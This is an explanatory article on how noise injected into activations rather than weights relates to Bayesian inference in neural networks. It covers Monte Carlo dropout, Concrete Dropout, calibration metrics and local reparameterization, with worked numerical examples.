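# Random activations instead of random weights in neural networks, and how closely this approximates Bayesian inference

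## Weight noise, activation noise and how uncertainty is measured

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over many plausible weight settings, and the disagreement among those settings measures the prediction's uncertainty. Because this averaging takes a lot of computation, some networks instead keep the weights fixed and add randomness to the values that units pass on, to the pooling or normalisation steps between layers, or to the activation function itself. Such a network gives slightly different answers each time it is run on the same image. The spread of these answers resembles Bayesian uncertainty but isn't necessarily the same.

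### Layers, posteriors and forward passes

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x from the layer below, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The entries of Wx + b are called pre-activations. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are called activations, and they are the input to the next layer.

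Write w for all the weights and biases together and D for the training data. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior p(w), which states how plausible each setting was before any data came in, and multiplies it by the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the data under that setting. Rescaled to a total of one, the product is the posterior, p(w | D). The predictive distribution for a new input x averages over it:

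p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, liken this to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute the integral for a network of practical size, so practitioners use a Monte Carlo average over T samples:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

Each wₜ is a draw from the posterior or, nearly always, from an approximation to it. A stochastic forward pass is one run of the network with a fresh draw. Weight noise is randomness in the parameters, as here, where each draw gives one complete network.

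Activation noise randomizes the values that units pass on and leaves the weights fixed. The prediction is the same kind of average as with weight noise, with a noise vector zₜ in place of wₜ. The best-known case is Monte Carlo dropout, which sets random units to zero at prediction time. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) writes the dropout prediction as this kind of average, taken over random masks. Weight noise and activation noise are hard to tell apart in code, but the average can be computed just as easily when the draws have nothing to do with a posterior.

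### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and should shrink as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more data do not remove it. The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, H, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely:

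- total uncertainty = H of the averaged prediction
- aleatoric part = the average of H over the individual passes
- epistemic part = total minus aleatoric

The epistemic part of the uncertainty measures how much the passes disagree. For example, with two classes, if one pass gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.69. Each pass has entropy 0.33, so the epistemic part is about 0.37. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric.

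*Scalable Bayesian neural networks by layer-wise input augmentation* (Trinh, Kaski and Heinonen, 2020) applies this formula to a network whose only random quantities are multipliers on each layer's inputs. The mathematics allows this, but the result can mislead for all designs of this kind, because any noise that makes forward passes disagree counts as "epistemic", even if the designer chose the size of that noise by hand.

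The split is unreliable even for true Bayesian networks. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, the 2026 taxonomy, notes that it depends on the model, because a richer model can learn structure in what had looked like noise. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with finite data the subtraction above only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate is sometimes bad.

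Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a cleaner counterexample to the claim that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. All training inputs are at X = 0, where labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the label at X = 1. The formula classifies all the uncertainty at X = 1 as epistemic, yet no amount of data from X = 0 reduces it, while a single label from X = 1 removes it. The claim therefore has to be restricted to data relevant to the prediction.

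### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. One picks a simple family of distributions q(w), for example an independent Gaussian for each weight, and looks for the member closest to p(w | D). Closeness here means a small KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero only when they coincide. Since the posterior is unknown, the optimiser works on a quantity it can estimate:

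L(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when typical draws from q fit the training data. The KL term grows as q moves away from the prior. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) state in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* that L(q) plus the divergence from q to the true posterior equals log p(D). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any increase in L(q) lowers that divergence by the same amount, which is the reason to maximise L.

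This guarantees only the best member of the chosen family. Independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, however long the optimisation runs. They also double the number of parameters, since each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation.

The same objective works for activation noise if q describes the noise variables and the weights are ordinary parameters to optimise. Trinh and colleagues do this, with a Gaussian prior centred on 1 for every multiplier. Training can then adjust the noise distribution to the data. Many other designs fix this distribution in advance and train only the weights, so the data cannot widen or narrow it.

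### One random number for each unit

Activation noise and weight noise meet in a piece of algebra. Let z be a vector with one random number per input of a layer, write z∘x for the entry-by-entry product, and let diag(z) be the square matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

W(z∘x) = (W·diag(z))x

Multiplying the inputs by z gives the same pre-activations as leaving the inputs alone and using the random weight matrix W·diag(z). A layer with three inputs and two outputs shows it:

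```
W = [ 1   2  -1 ]     x = (2, 1, 1)     z = (0.5, 2, 1)
    [ 3   0   4 ]

z∘x = (1, 2, 1)              W(z∘x) = (4, 7)

W·diag(z) = [ 0.5   4  -1 ]
            [ 1.5   0   4 ]     (W·diag(z))x = (4, 7)
```

Without noise, the output would have been (3, 10). Each column of W holds the outgoing weights of one input unit, and z scales the whole column by the same factor. The weights 1 and 3 in the first column became 0.5 and 1.5, and their ratio stays one to three for every draw of z. The zero in the second column stays zero. Larger weights therefore get more noise than smaller ones, regardless of what the data imply about each weight.

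In this example, the six weights depend on only three random numbers, so the possible values of W·diag(z) form a three-dimensional slice of a six-dimensional space. The distribution over the weights is singular because this slice has zero volume. The posterior under an ordinary Gaussian prior is not confined to a set of zero volume, so a layer with noise on its units cannot reproduce it exactly. In a convolutional layer, where a small filter slides across an image, each random multiplier usually scales a whole input channel, so all the weights applied to that channel share it.

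The identity requires z to have the same distribution for every input. If the noise depends on x, the implied weight matrix has a different distribution for each x, so the predictions don't come from a single distribution over networks. Additive noise is equivalent to adding a random bias and leaving the weights unchanged, because W(x + e) = Wx + We.

Even so few random numbers can, in principle, express a wide range of output distributions. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) prove that a wide enough network with n random biases can match essentially any continuous distribution over n-dimensional outputs, given the input. They also tested networks with only some weights random, across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior, and found no systematic gain from making all the weights random. On CIFAR-100,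 a set of small images in 100 classes, variational inference gave 77.7% accuracy when applied to every weight and 79.5% when restricted to the input layer.

That result supports using designs that need little computation as predictors, but it doesn't mean they approximate the full posterior. The biases in the theorem don't have to be learned, because they only supply randomness, which the fixed weights then transform into the required distribution.

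### What the draws cost

The main reason to move noise from the weights to the activations is to reduce computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so independent weight noise takes a million random numbers per draw, while noise on the activations takes a thousand. During training, gradients are less noisy when every example in a batch has its own draw. For a batch of M examples, Kingma and colleagues count M million random numbers with separate weight matrices and M thousand with noise on the activations. Separate matrices also prevent the layer from processing the batch in a single large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors handle efficiently.

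Whole networks show similar ratios. Trinh and colleagues count 26 million weights and 24,579 input nodes in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, treating each convolutional channel as one node. WideResNet-28x10, a wider network, has 36 million weights and 9,475 input nodes by the same count.

On battery-powered chips, generating random numbers takes a large share of the energy. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) estimates that one 8-bit Gaussian random number takes 119 to 229 picojoules in conventional 28-nanometre circuitry, against about 2 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication. At these rates, the million multiplications in the example layer use 2 microjoules, a million Gaussian draws use 119 to 229 microjoules, and a thousand draws use at most 0.23 microjoules. A fair coin flip, which is enough to drop a unit half the time, uses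 about as much energy as one multiplication.

*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower overhead for weight noise, about 6.2 times the energy per operation for each sampling pass. Both estimates come from researchers proposing a more efficient generator, who have little reason to understate the overhead.

The noise can also be coarser. Ahmed and colleagues dropped whole feature maps (the output of one filter over the entire image) instead of single values, which cut the number of dropout circuits per layer by a factor of 9 and energy use by a factor of 94.

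Better hardware may eventually weaken the argument for activation noise. *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026) still describes Gaussian generators inside memory as a critical bottleneck, but its generator needs only about a sixtieth of a picojoule per sample. The generator that Enciso and colleagues built needs less than a thousandth of a picojoule, but its samples are only roughly Gaussian. Weight noise would still require storing a spread for every weight, though activation noise doesn't remove the need for T forward passes.

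### Scores for predicted probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks tend to fail this test by being overconfident, and they used expected calibration error (ECE) as their main measure. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

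ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions over three classes (cat, dog and toad) with five equal bins, of which the lowest two are empty:

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, 0.51 | 0.545 | 1/2 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.64, 0.70, 0.63 | 0.688 | 3/4 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
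| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.83 | 0.867 | 2/3 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

The weighted sum is 0.104. With ten bins, the ECE of the same nine predictions is 0.176 if each bin includes its upper edge and 0.236 if it includes its lower edge, because one confidence is exactly 0.70. Having only nine predictions exaggerates the effect, but sensitivity to binning is a long-standing criticism of ECE. A more serious one is that a model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing between the pictures at all. If seven animals in ten are cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" to every picture has an ECE of zero.

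Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids that loophole. It is the average of −log p over the test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer, and lower is better. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) calculates it by summing (pₖ − yₖ)² over the classes, with yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and averaging over the test set. Unlike ECE, both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score.

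The Brier score and NLL can still disagree. On Pavlovic's nine predictions, the Brier score is 0.60, better than the 0.67 for a uniform guess over three classes, but the NLL is 1.30, worse than the uniform guess's 1.10. More than four-fifths of that NLL comes from three confident mistakes, where the true class had received a probability of 5% or less. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) lists this weight on tail probabilities as the drawback of NLL.

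Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs have uncertainties 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.6, five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty by a hundred would not change it.

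### Good scores from a wrong posterior

A good NLL or ECE does not show that a method has found the posterior, though many papers treat it as a sign that it has. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample by training small networks on 80 points from a smooth curve, with no points between −1 and 1. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally demanding sampling method that comes as near to the true posterior as anything available, and it gave wide uncertainty in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation, gave the same mean prediction with far narrower uncertainty, too narrow for that model and prior. It still had a better average test log-likelihood than HMC (−0.25 against −0.42), because the curve happened to run through the gap where it had predicted.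 Calibration measures can mislead for the same reason.

The problem also occurs without a neural network. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise varied with x, using a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then widened an accurate approximation of this posterior step by step, and the test score kept improving. The best-scoring version put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher who chose an approximation by its test score could no longer rule out a slope of zero.

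Test log-likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data. The posterior is the correct inference only for a given model and prior. If those are wrong, an error in the inference can cancel an error in the model and improve the score. Good calibration is even easier to get without a posterior. Guo and colleagues corrected poor calibration on most of their datasets by dividing the network's logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. A claim that activation noise approximates Bayesian inference therefore needs either a direct comparison with a method like HMC, which is itself imperfect on large networks, or an argument based on how the noise works.

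An argument of that kind depends on three properties of the design. The first is what is random. If the noise translates into one fixed distribution over weights, as W·diag(z) does, there is at least a candidate posterior to examine. The second is whether the data shape the noise. A posterior changes with the data, whereas a drop rate fixed at one half stays there however many examples are added. The third is whether inputs share one draw. A shared draw gives one function that can be evaluated anywhere. With a fresh draw for every input, the prediction at each single point can be exactly the same, but the link between predictions at neighbouring points is lost.

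## Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples. Each time the network processes a training example, the software sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, independently of the other units. A mask of zeros and ones marks which units are dropped and which are kept, and the next example gets a new mask. Most software also divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, so that the next layer receives the same total on average as it would without dropout. At test time, users normally turn dropout off and run the full network once, which gives a single prediction rather than a spread of predictions.

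Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) keeps dropout on at test time and averages the outputs of several forward passes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, and that ordinary dropout training already fits the approximation. If so, a network trained with dropout could give uncertainty estimates without retraining or extra parameters.

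### From masks to a variational objective

The original derivation concerns deep Gaussian processes, stacked models that put probability distributions directly on functions. A companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), gives a shorter version of the derivation for a network with random weights.

Start with the approximating distribution q(w). Let Mᵢ be the matrix of ordinary, trainable weights in layer i, and let zᵢ be a vector of independent coin flips (Bernoulli variables), each equal to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise. By the identity for noise on a layer's inputs, dropout gives the random weight matrix

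Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

Each column of Wᵢ is either the corresponding column of Mᵢ or all zeros. (Here p is always the probability of dropping a unit. In the 2015 papers it is the probability of keeping one.)

Maximising L(q) over N training examples means minimising

−Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

There are too many possible masks to average over, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate each expectation from a single mask, sampled anew for each example. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, and it is the same one that dropout training computes.

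For regression, suppose each target y equals the network's output ŷ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision. The negative log-likelihood of one example is then a scaled squared error, (τ/2)(y − ŷ)², plus a constant. For classification, the negative log-likelihood is the usual cross-entropy loss, and τ is 1.

The KL term remains. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/l² on every weight, it comes to approximately ((1 − p)l²/2)‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Dividing the whole objective by τN gives

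loss = (1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2τN)

This is the standard dropout loss with weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. (Biases get a similar penalty without the factor 1 − p. Software that rescales the surviving units needs 1/(1 − p) in place of 1 − p, because it stores the weights on a different scale.)

### What the match needs

The likelihood half of this argument is clean. The KL half takes several approximations, which Gal and Ghahramani set out in their appendix.

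A dropout mask leaves each weight column either exactly M or exactly zero. All of the column's probability is then on two points, so its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width σ. The divergence now contains a term that grows without limit as σ shrinks, so they fix σ at a tiny value, such as 10⁻³³, which makes the term a large constant. This constant doesn't affect training, but it does affect any claim about how close q is to the posterior.

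The divergence has no exact formula, even with narrow Gaussians. The approximation above assumes that the layers are wide and the weights are distributed like draws from a normal distribution, so that the two Gaussians for each column barely overlap.

The prior must also be the Gaussian whose length-scale l satisfies the equation for λ. In practice, people choose λ first by trying values on held-out data. This fixes only the ratio l²/τ, so many combinations of prior and noise level fit the same trained network. For instance, with N = 1,000, p = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the noise variance is 0.22 if l = 1 and 0.056 if l = 2.

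Finally, the dropout rate p has to stay fixed. The full KL term includes the entropy of the coin flips that decide which units to drop. This entropy depends only on p, so it can be ignored as long as p doesn't change.

MC dropout has a single distribution over weights, but the data affect that distribution only through the trained weights M. A weight with trained value m has variance p(1 − p)m² across masks, regardless of the number of training examples. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) calls this a degeneracy because, with p fixed, training can lower epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking the weights, and a network with very small weights can't fit the data.

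### Predictions from several passes

The test-time procedure is short:

1. Put the network in test mode but leave the dropout layers random.
2. Run the input T times, with fresh masks each time, and record the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T.
3. Average them to get the predictive mean.
4. Compute their variance and add the variance of the observation noise.

In symbols, for a single output,

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

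variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

The variance across passes covers only uncertainty about the weights, so 1/τ is added to account for noise in a new measurement. Without that term, intervals for new measurements would be too narrow even if the weight uncertainty were estimated perfectly. Classification needs no extra term because the class probabilities already account for noisy labels. One averages the probabilities across passes and applies the entropy formulas.

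Here is one input going through a network with three hidden units, with dropout on the hidden units only:

```
x = (1, 2)

first layer  [ 2  0 ]
             [ 0  2 ]      hidden units h = ReLU(2, 4, 3) = (2, 4, 3)
             [ 1  1 ]

output weights (0.5, 1, 1)     contributions (1, 4, 3)
output without dropout: 1 + 4 + 3 = 8

p = 0.5, so the surviving units count double:
mask (1, 1, 0)     2 × (1 + 4) = 10
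mask (0, 1, 1)     2 × (4 + 3) = 14
mask (1, 0, 0)     2 × 1       =  2
```

The mean of the three passes is 8.67 and their variance is 24.9. If the observation noise has variance 2, the predictive variance is 26.9, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.2. Over all eight possible masks, the mean is exactly 8 and the variance across passes is 26.

When dropout is applied just before a linear output, as here, that variance equals p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions. In the example it is 1 × (1 + 16 + 9) = 26. The training data affect the variance only through the weights. If the input doubles to (2, 4), every contribution doubles and the variance rises to 104, regardless of where the training inputs lie.

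Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model is not calibrated and that its uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data. They suggest comparing a new point's uncertainty with the uncertainties on the training set instead of reading it as an absolute number.

### Rate, layers, passes and shared masks

For fixed weights, the dropout rate directly sets the spread of the predictions. The example's variance of 26 at p = 0.5 would be 2.9 at p = 0.1. Retraining can undo some of this difference because the weights adjust to the noise. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with the saturating tanh function at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the uncertainties differed early on but were almost indistinguishable once training had converged. They used a rate of 0.5 for a digit classifier and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with 50 hidden units. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven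 Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) states that too low a rate makes the predictive variance collapse and too high a rate damages the model.

The derivation puts dropout before every weight layer. The method treats the weights of any layer without dropout as known exactly. Convolutional networks traditionally had dropout only near the output, since adding it after convolutions increased test error. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the use of a single pass at test time. On LeNet, a small image classifier, dropout after every layer gave poor results with one pass through the full network, but averaging 50 random passes with the same weights gave the lowest error of all the variants. Placing dropout only before the last layer takes less computation, however, because the lower layers run just once per input and only the last step is repeated.

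If the input is a single number, a dropout rate of 0.5 in the first layer means that half of the sampled functions do not depend on the input at all. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, therefore sets the first-layer rate to zero.

Running more passes measures the spread that the method implies more precisely but does not change it. The error in the estimated mean falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of passes, so in the worked example it is about 1.6 after 10 passes and 0.5 after 100. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 20 passes clearly reduced test error, and the error had settled by 100. The computation grows in proportion to T, although the passes can run in parallel.

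Test inputs can share a dropout mask or each have their own. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, plotted both versions. One mask for the whole test set gives a smooth curve, while a new mask at every point gives a jagged line. Separate masks give less noisy estimates of the mean and variance. Anyone who adds up predictions, for example to forecast demand for a whole week, needs a shared mask because the errors may be correlated.

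### The original experiments

The results that made MC dropout popular come from small networks and are now mainly of historical interest. One test used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a point far beyond the data, an ordinary dropout network confidently predicted an implausible value. MC dropout predicted a similar value with a wide uncertainty band. The band kept widening with distance in ReLU networks but stayed bounded in tanh networks, as one would expect given that tanh levels off for large inputs. None of the models that Gal and Ghahramani tried continued the yearly cycle.

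They also rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The classifier called the first five images a 1, the next two a 5 and the last five a 7. For the middle images, the probability of the winning class varied across passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which would be a good reason to refer those images to a person. In a test on gaps in a record of solar irradiance, the uncertainty bands were too narrow, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to the general tendency of variational inference to understate uncertainty.

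The main numerical comparison tested dropout against a variational method that Graves published in 2011 and probabilistic backpropagation on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten, and the lowest or joint-lowest error on nine. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on five of them, along with two later runs from *Uncertainty Quality*, one with ten times as much training and one that also had a second hidden layer.

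| Dataset | Examples | Graves's method | Probabilistic backpropagation | Dropout | Dropout, longer training | Dropout, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | 2.39 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
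| Protein structure | 45,730 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.70 |

The last two columns weaken the case that the first comparison measured the quality of uncertainty. On the energy data, dropout beat probabilistic backpropagation by 0.05, and training the same dropout network for longer gained another 0.27. Much of the score came from fitting the mean better. Gal and Ghahramani had also tuned τ on held-out data, so the width of the predictive distribution depended on that tuning as well as the masks. According to the thesis chapter, HMC did best on average when Bui and colleagues repeated the set-up with more methods in 2016.

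Gal and Ghahramani tested the accuracy of three existing kinds of network on CIFAR-10, replacing the single test-time pass with the average of 100 random passes. Error fell from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. They saw no improvement on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Averaging also failed to prevent overfitting when they cut MNIST to 1,875 training examples. They attributed this to the coin-flip distribution, which they called "a fairly weak approximation".

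### Learning the rate from data

One objection is that the user chooses the dropout rate p, which largely determines the uncertainty estimate. One can try several rates and keep the one with the best held-out likelihood, but the number of combinations of per-layer rates grows exponentially with the number of layers, and a large vision model takes days to train even once. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and colleagues instead optimise p as part of variational inference.

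For this they need the entropy term that a fixed rate allows one to ignore. For a layer with K input units, the KL divergence is, up to constants,

((1 − p)l²/2)‖M‖² − K·H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half, more strongly in wider layers. The likelihood favours a lower rate because noise makes the training data harder to fit. The KL term is divided by N in the per-example objective, so the likelihood gains influence over the rate as data accumulate. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy penalty per example by 3.8 units with 100 examples, but by only 0.04 with 10,000.

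There is a technical obstacle. Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to p, and a coin flip jumps between 0 and 1 with nothing in between. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution:

z̃ = sigmoid( (1/t) · [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] )

Here u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function maps any number into that range, and the temperature t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. The layer multiplies each unit by 1 − z̃. With p = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.9 gives z̃ = 0.9997 and reduces the unit almost to zero, while u = 0.7 gives z̃ = 0.005 and leaves it almost unchanged. A slight change in p now changes z̃ slightly, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust p.

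Gal and colleagues trained networks on points generated from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. With more data, epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value. The rates fell as they should, but 0.2 to 0.4 is still high for a straight line after 10,000 observations. Gal and colleagues attributed the high rates to the size of the network, which had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers did fall to zero once there were enough examples.

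Learned dropout rates performed about as well as hand-tuned ones. On nine of the regression datasets, learned rates gave a better log-likelihood than fixed rates on four and a worse one on five, and even this required a final step that refitted the noise level. When the task was to label every pixel in street scenes, overlap with the correct regions was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4% with learned rates. Both dropout results used random passes. Learned rates also improved calibration on this task, but their greater benefit was saving weeks of tuning.

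Concrete Dropout only partly addresses the criticism that Monte Carlo dropout is arbitrary. The prior length-scale still controls the balance between the terms of the objective, and Gal and colleagues chose it by hand for the regression datasets, using held-out performance. Each layer also has a single dropout rate, so the data can change the noise level of a whole layer but can't change it separately for the units that the data barely constrain.

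### Use in 2026

MC dropout is still a standard baseline more than a decade later. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call it widely used and compare it on images of clothing with conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate. It is also a baseline for detecting unfamiliar images in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) and for predicting mental health in *Beyond Semantics* (2026). *probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, includes it alongside DropConnect, which drops individual weights. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses it as the main method, with two dropout layers on top of a pretrained vision transformer in nearly all its experiments. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) modifies the method.

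The settings have changed little. *probly* uses a rate of 0.5 with 100 passes, *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses 0.5 before the last layer with 20 passes, and the vision-transformer study also uses 0.5. Some current work uses learned rates. The crash-simulation study, for example, puts 25 Concrete Dropout layers into a transformer, runs 50 passes per case, and compares the results with those of an ensemble of separately trained networks. But a fixed 0.5 is so common that many published "MC dropout" baselines show only how that conventional setting performs, and a tuned version might do better.

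*Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System Identification* (2026) uses MC dropout because it needs only one trained network, but warns that its uncertainty estimates are sensitive to the dropout rate and may be too low far from the training data. These limitations are a problem for active learning, which uses the estimates to decide where to collect data next.

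## Gaussian noise moved from weights to activations

Monte Carlo dropout starts with noise on the units and derives a distribution over weights that would produce it. Local reparameterization, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead starts with independent Gaussian weights. It calculates the noise they cause in each pre-activation and samples that noise directly, without drawing the weights. In a fully connected network, this changes the amount of computation but leaves the predictions for a single input the same. It does change the joint predictions for several inputs.

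### From random weights to random pre-activations

Take one unit in a fully connected layer. Its inputs are x₁, …, x_K, and each weight wᵢ is an independent Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Ignoring the bias, the pre-activation is b = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Multiplying a Gaussian variable by a fixed number x multiplies its mean by x and its variance by x². A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance are the sums of theirs. Therefore

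b ~ N(γ, δ), with γ = Σᵢ xᵢμᵢ and δ = Σᵢ xᵢ²σᵢ²

To sample b, draw one standard normal number ζ and compute b = γ + √δ·ζ. With weight means (0.5, −0.3), weight variances (0.04, 0.01) and input (1, 2), this gives

γ = 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.3) = −0.1

δ = 1² × 0.04 + 2² × 0.01 = 0.08

For a single input, sampling the pre-activations b gives the network's output exactly the same distribution as sampling the weights, though that distribution needn't be Gaussian. The weights affect the rest of the network only through b, and b has the same distribution either way. Each unit in the layer has its own weights, so the pre-activations of different units are independent given the input. The next layer's weights are independent of this layer's, so the same step works there, with the sampled activations as input.

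The local reparameterisation trick is named after an older method, the reparameterisation trick, which writes a random weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal number. Gradient descent can then adjust μ and σ. *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients* (2025) calls the older method global because every input shares one draw of the weights. The local version makes a separate draw for each input.

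### The covariance term in the gradient

Training estimates the expected log-likelihood from a batch of M examples out of N. Let Lᵢ be the log-likelihood of example i under its random draw. Kingma and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is

N² · [ (1/M)·Var(Lᵢ) + ((M − 1)/M)·Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) ]

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, but the covariance term does not, because all the examples share one draw of the weights and a bad draw tends to worsen the predictions for many of them at once. Suppose each example has variance 1 and each pair has covariance 0.1, and ignore the factor N². The variance of the estimate is then 0.19 for a batch of 10 and 0.101 for a batch of 1,000, so a hundred times as much computation doesn't quite halve it. With separate noise for each example, the covariance is zero and the two figures become 0.1 and 0.001. When examples share weights, the gradients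 used in training have the same problem.

A separate weight matrix for every example would also remove the covariance, at a much higher cost. On the graphics processor that Kingma and colleagues used, one pass through the training data took 1,635 seconds with separate matrices and 7.4 seconds with noise on the pre-activations. They also measured the variance of the gradients for a digit classifier, using batches of 1,000:

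| Noise during training | Top layer, after 10 epochs | Top layer, after 100 epochs | Bottom layer, after 10 epochs | Bottom layer, after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One weight draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Noise on pre-activations | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

The second and third rows differ by roughly a factor of two for a different reason. A thousand random weights feed each unit, so the effect of any one weight on the loss is hard to separate from the rest. With local reparameterization, a single random number determines the pre-activation, so its effect is much easier to estimate.

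This is valid because the training objective is a sum over examples, and each term involves the network's output at only one input. The objective therefore doesn't depend on how outputs at different inputs vary together.

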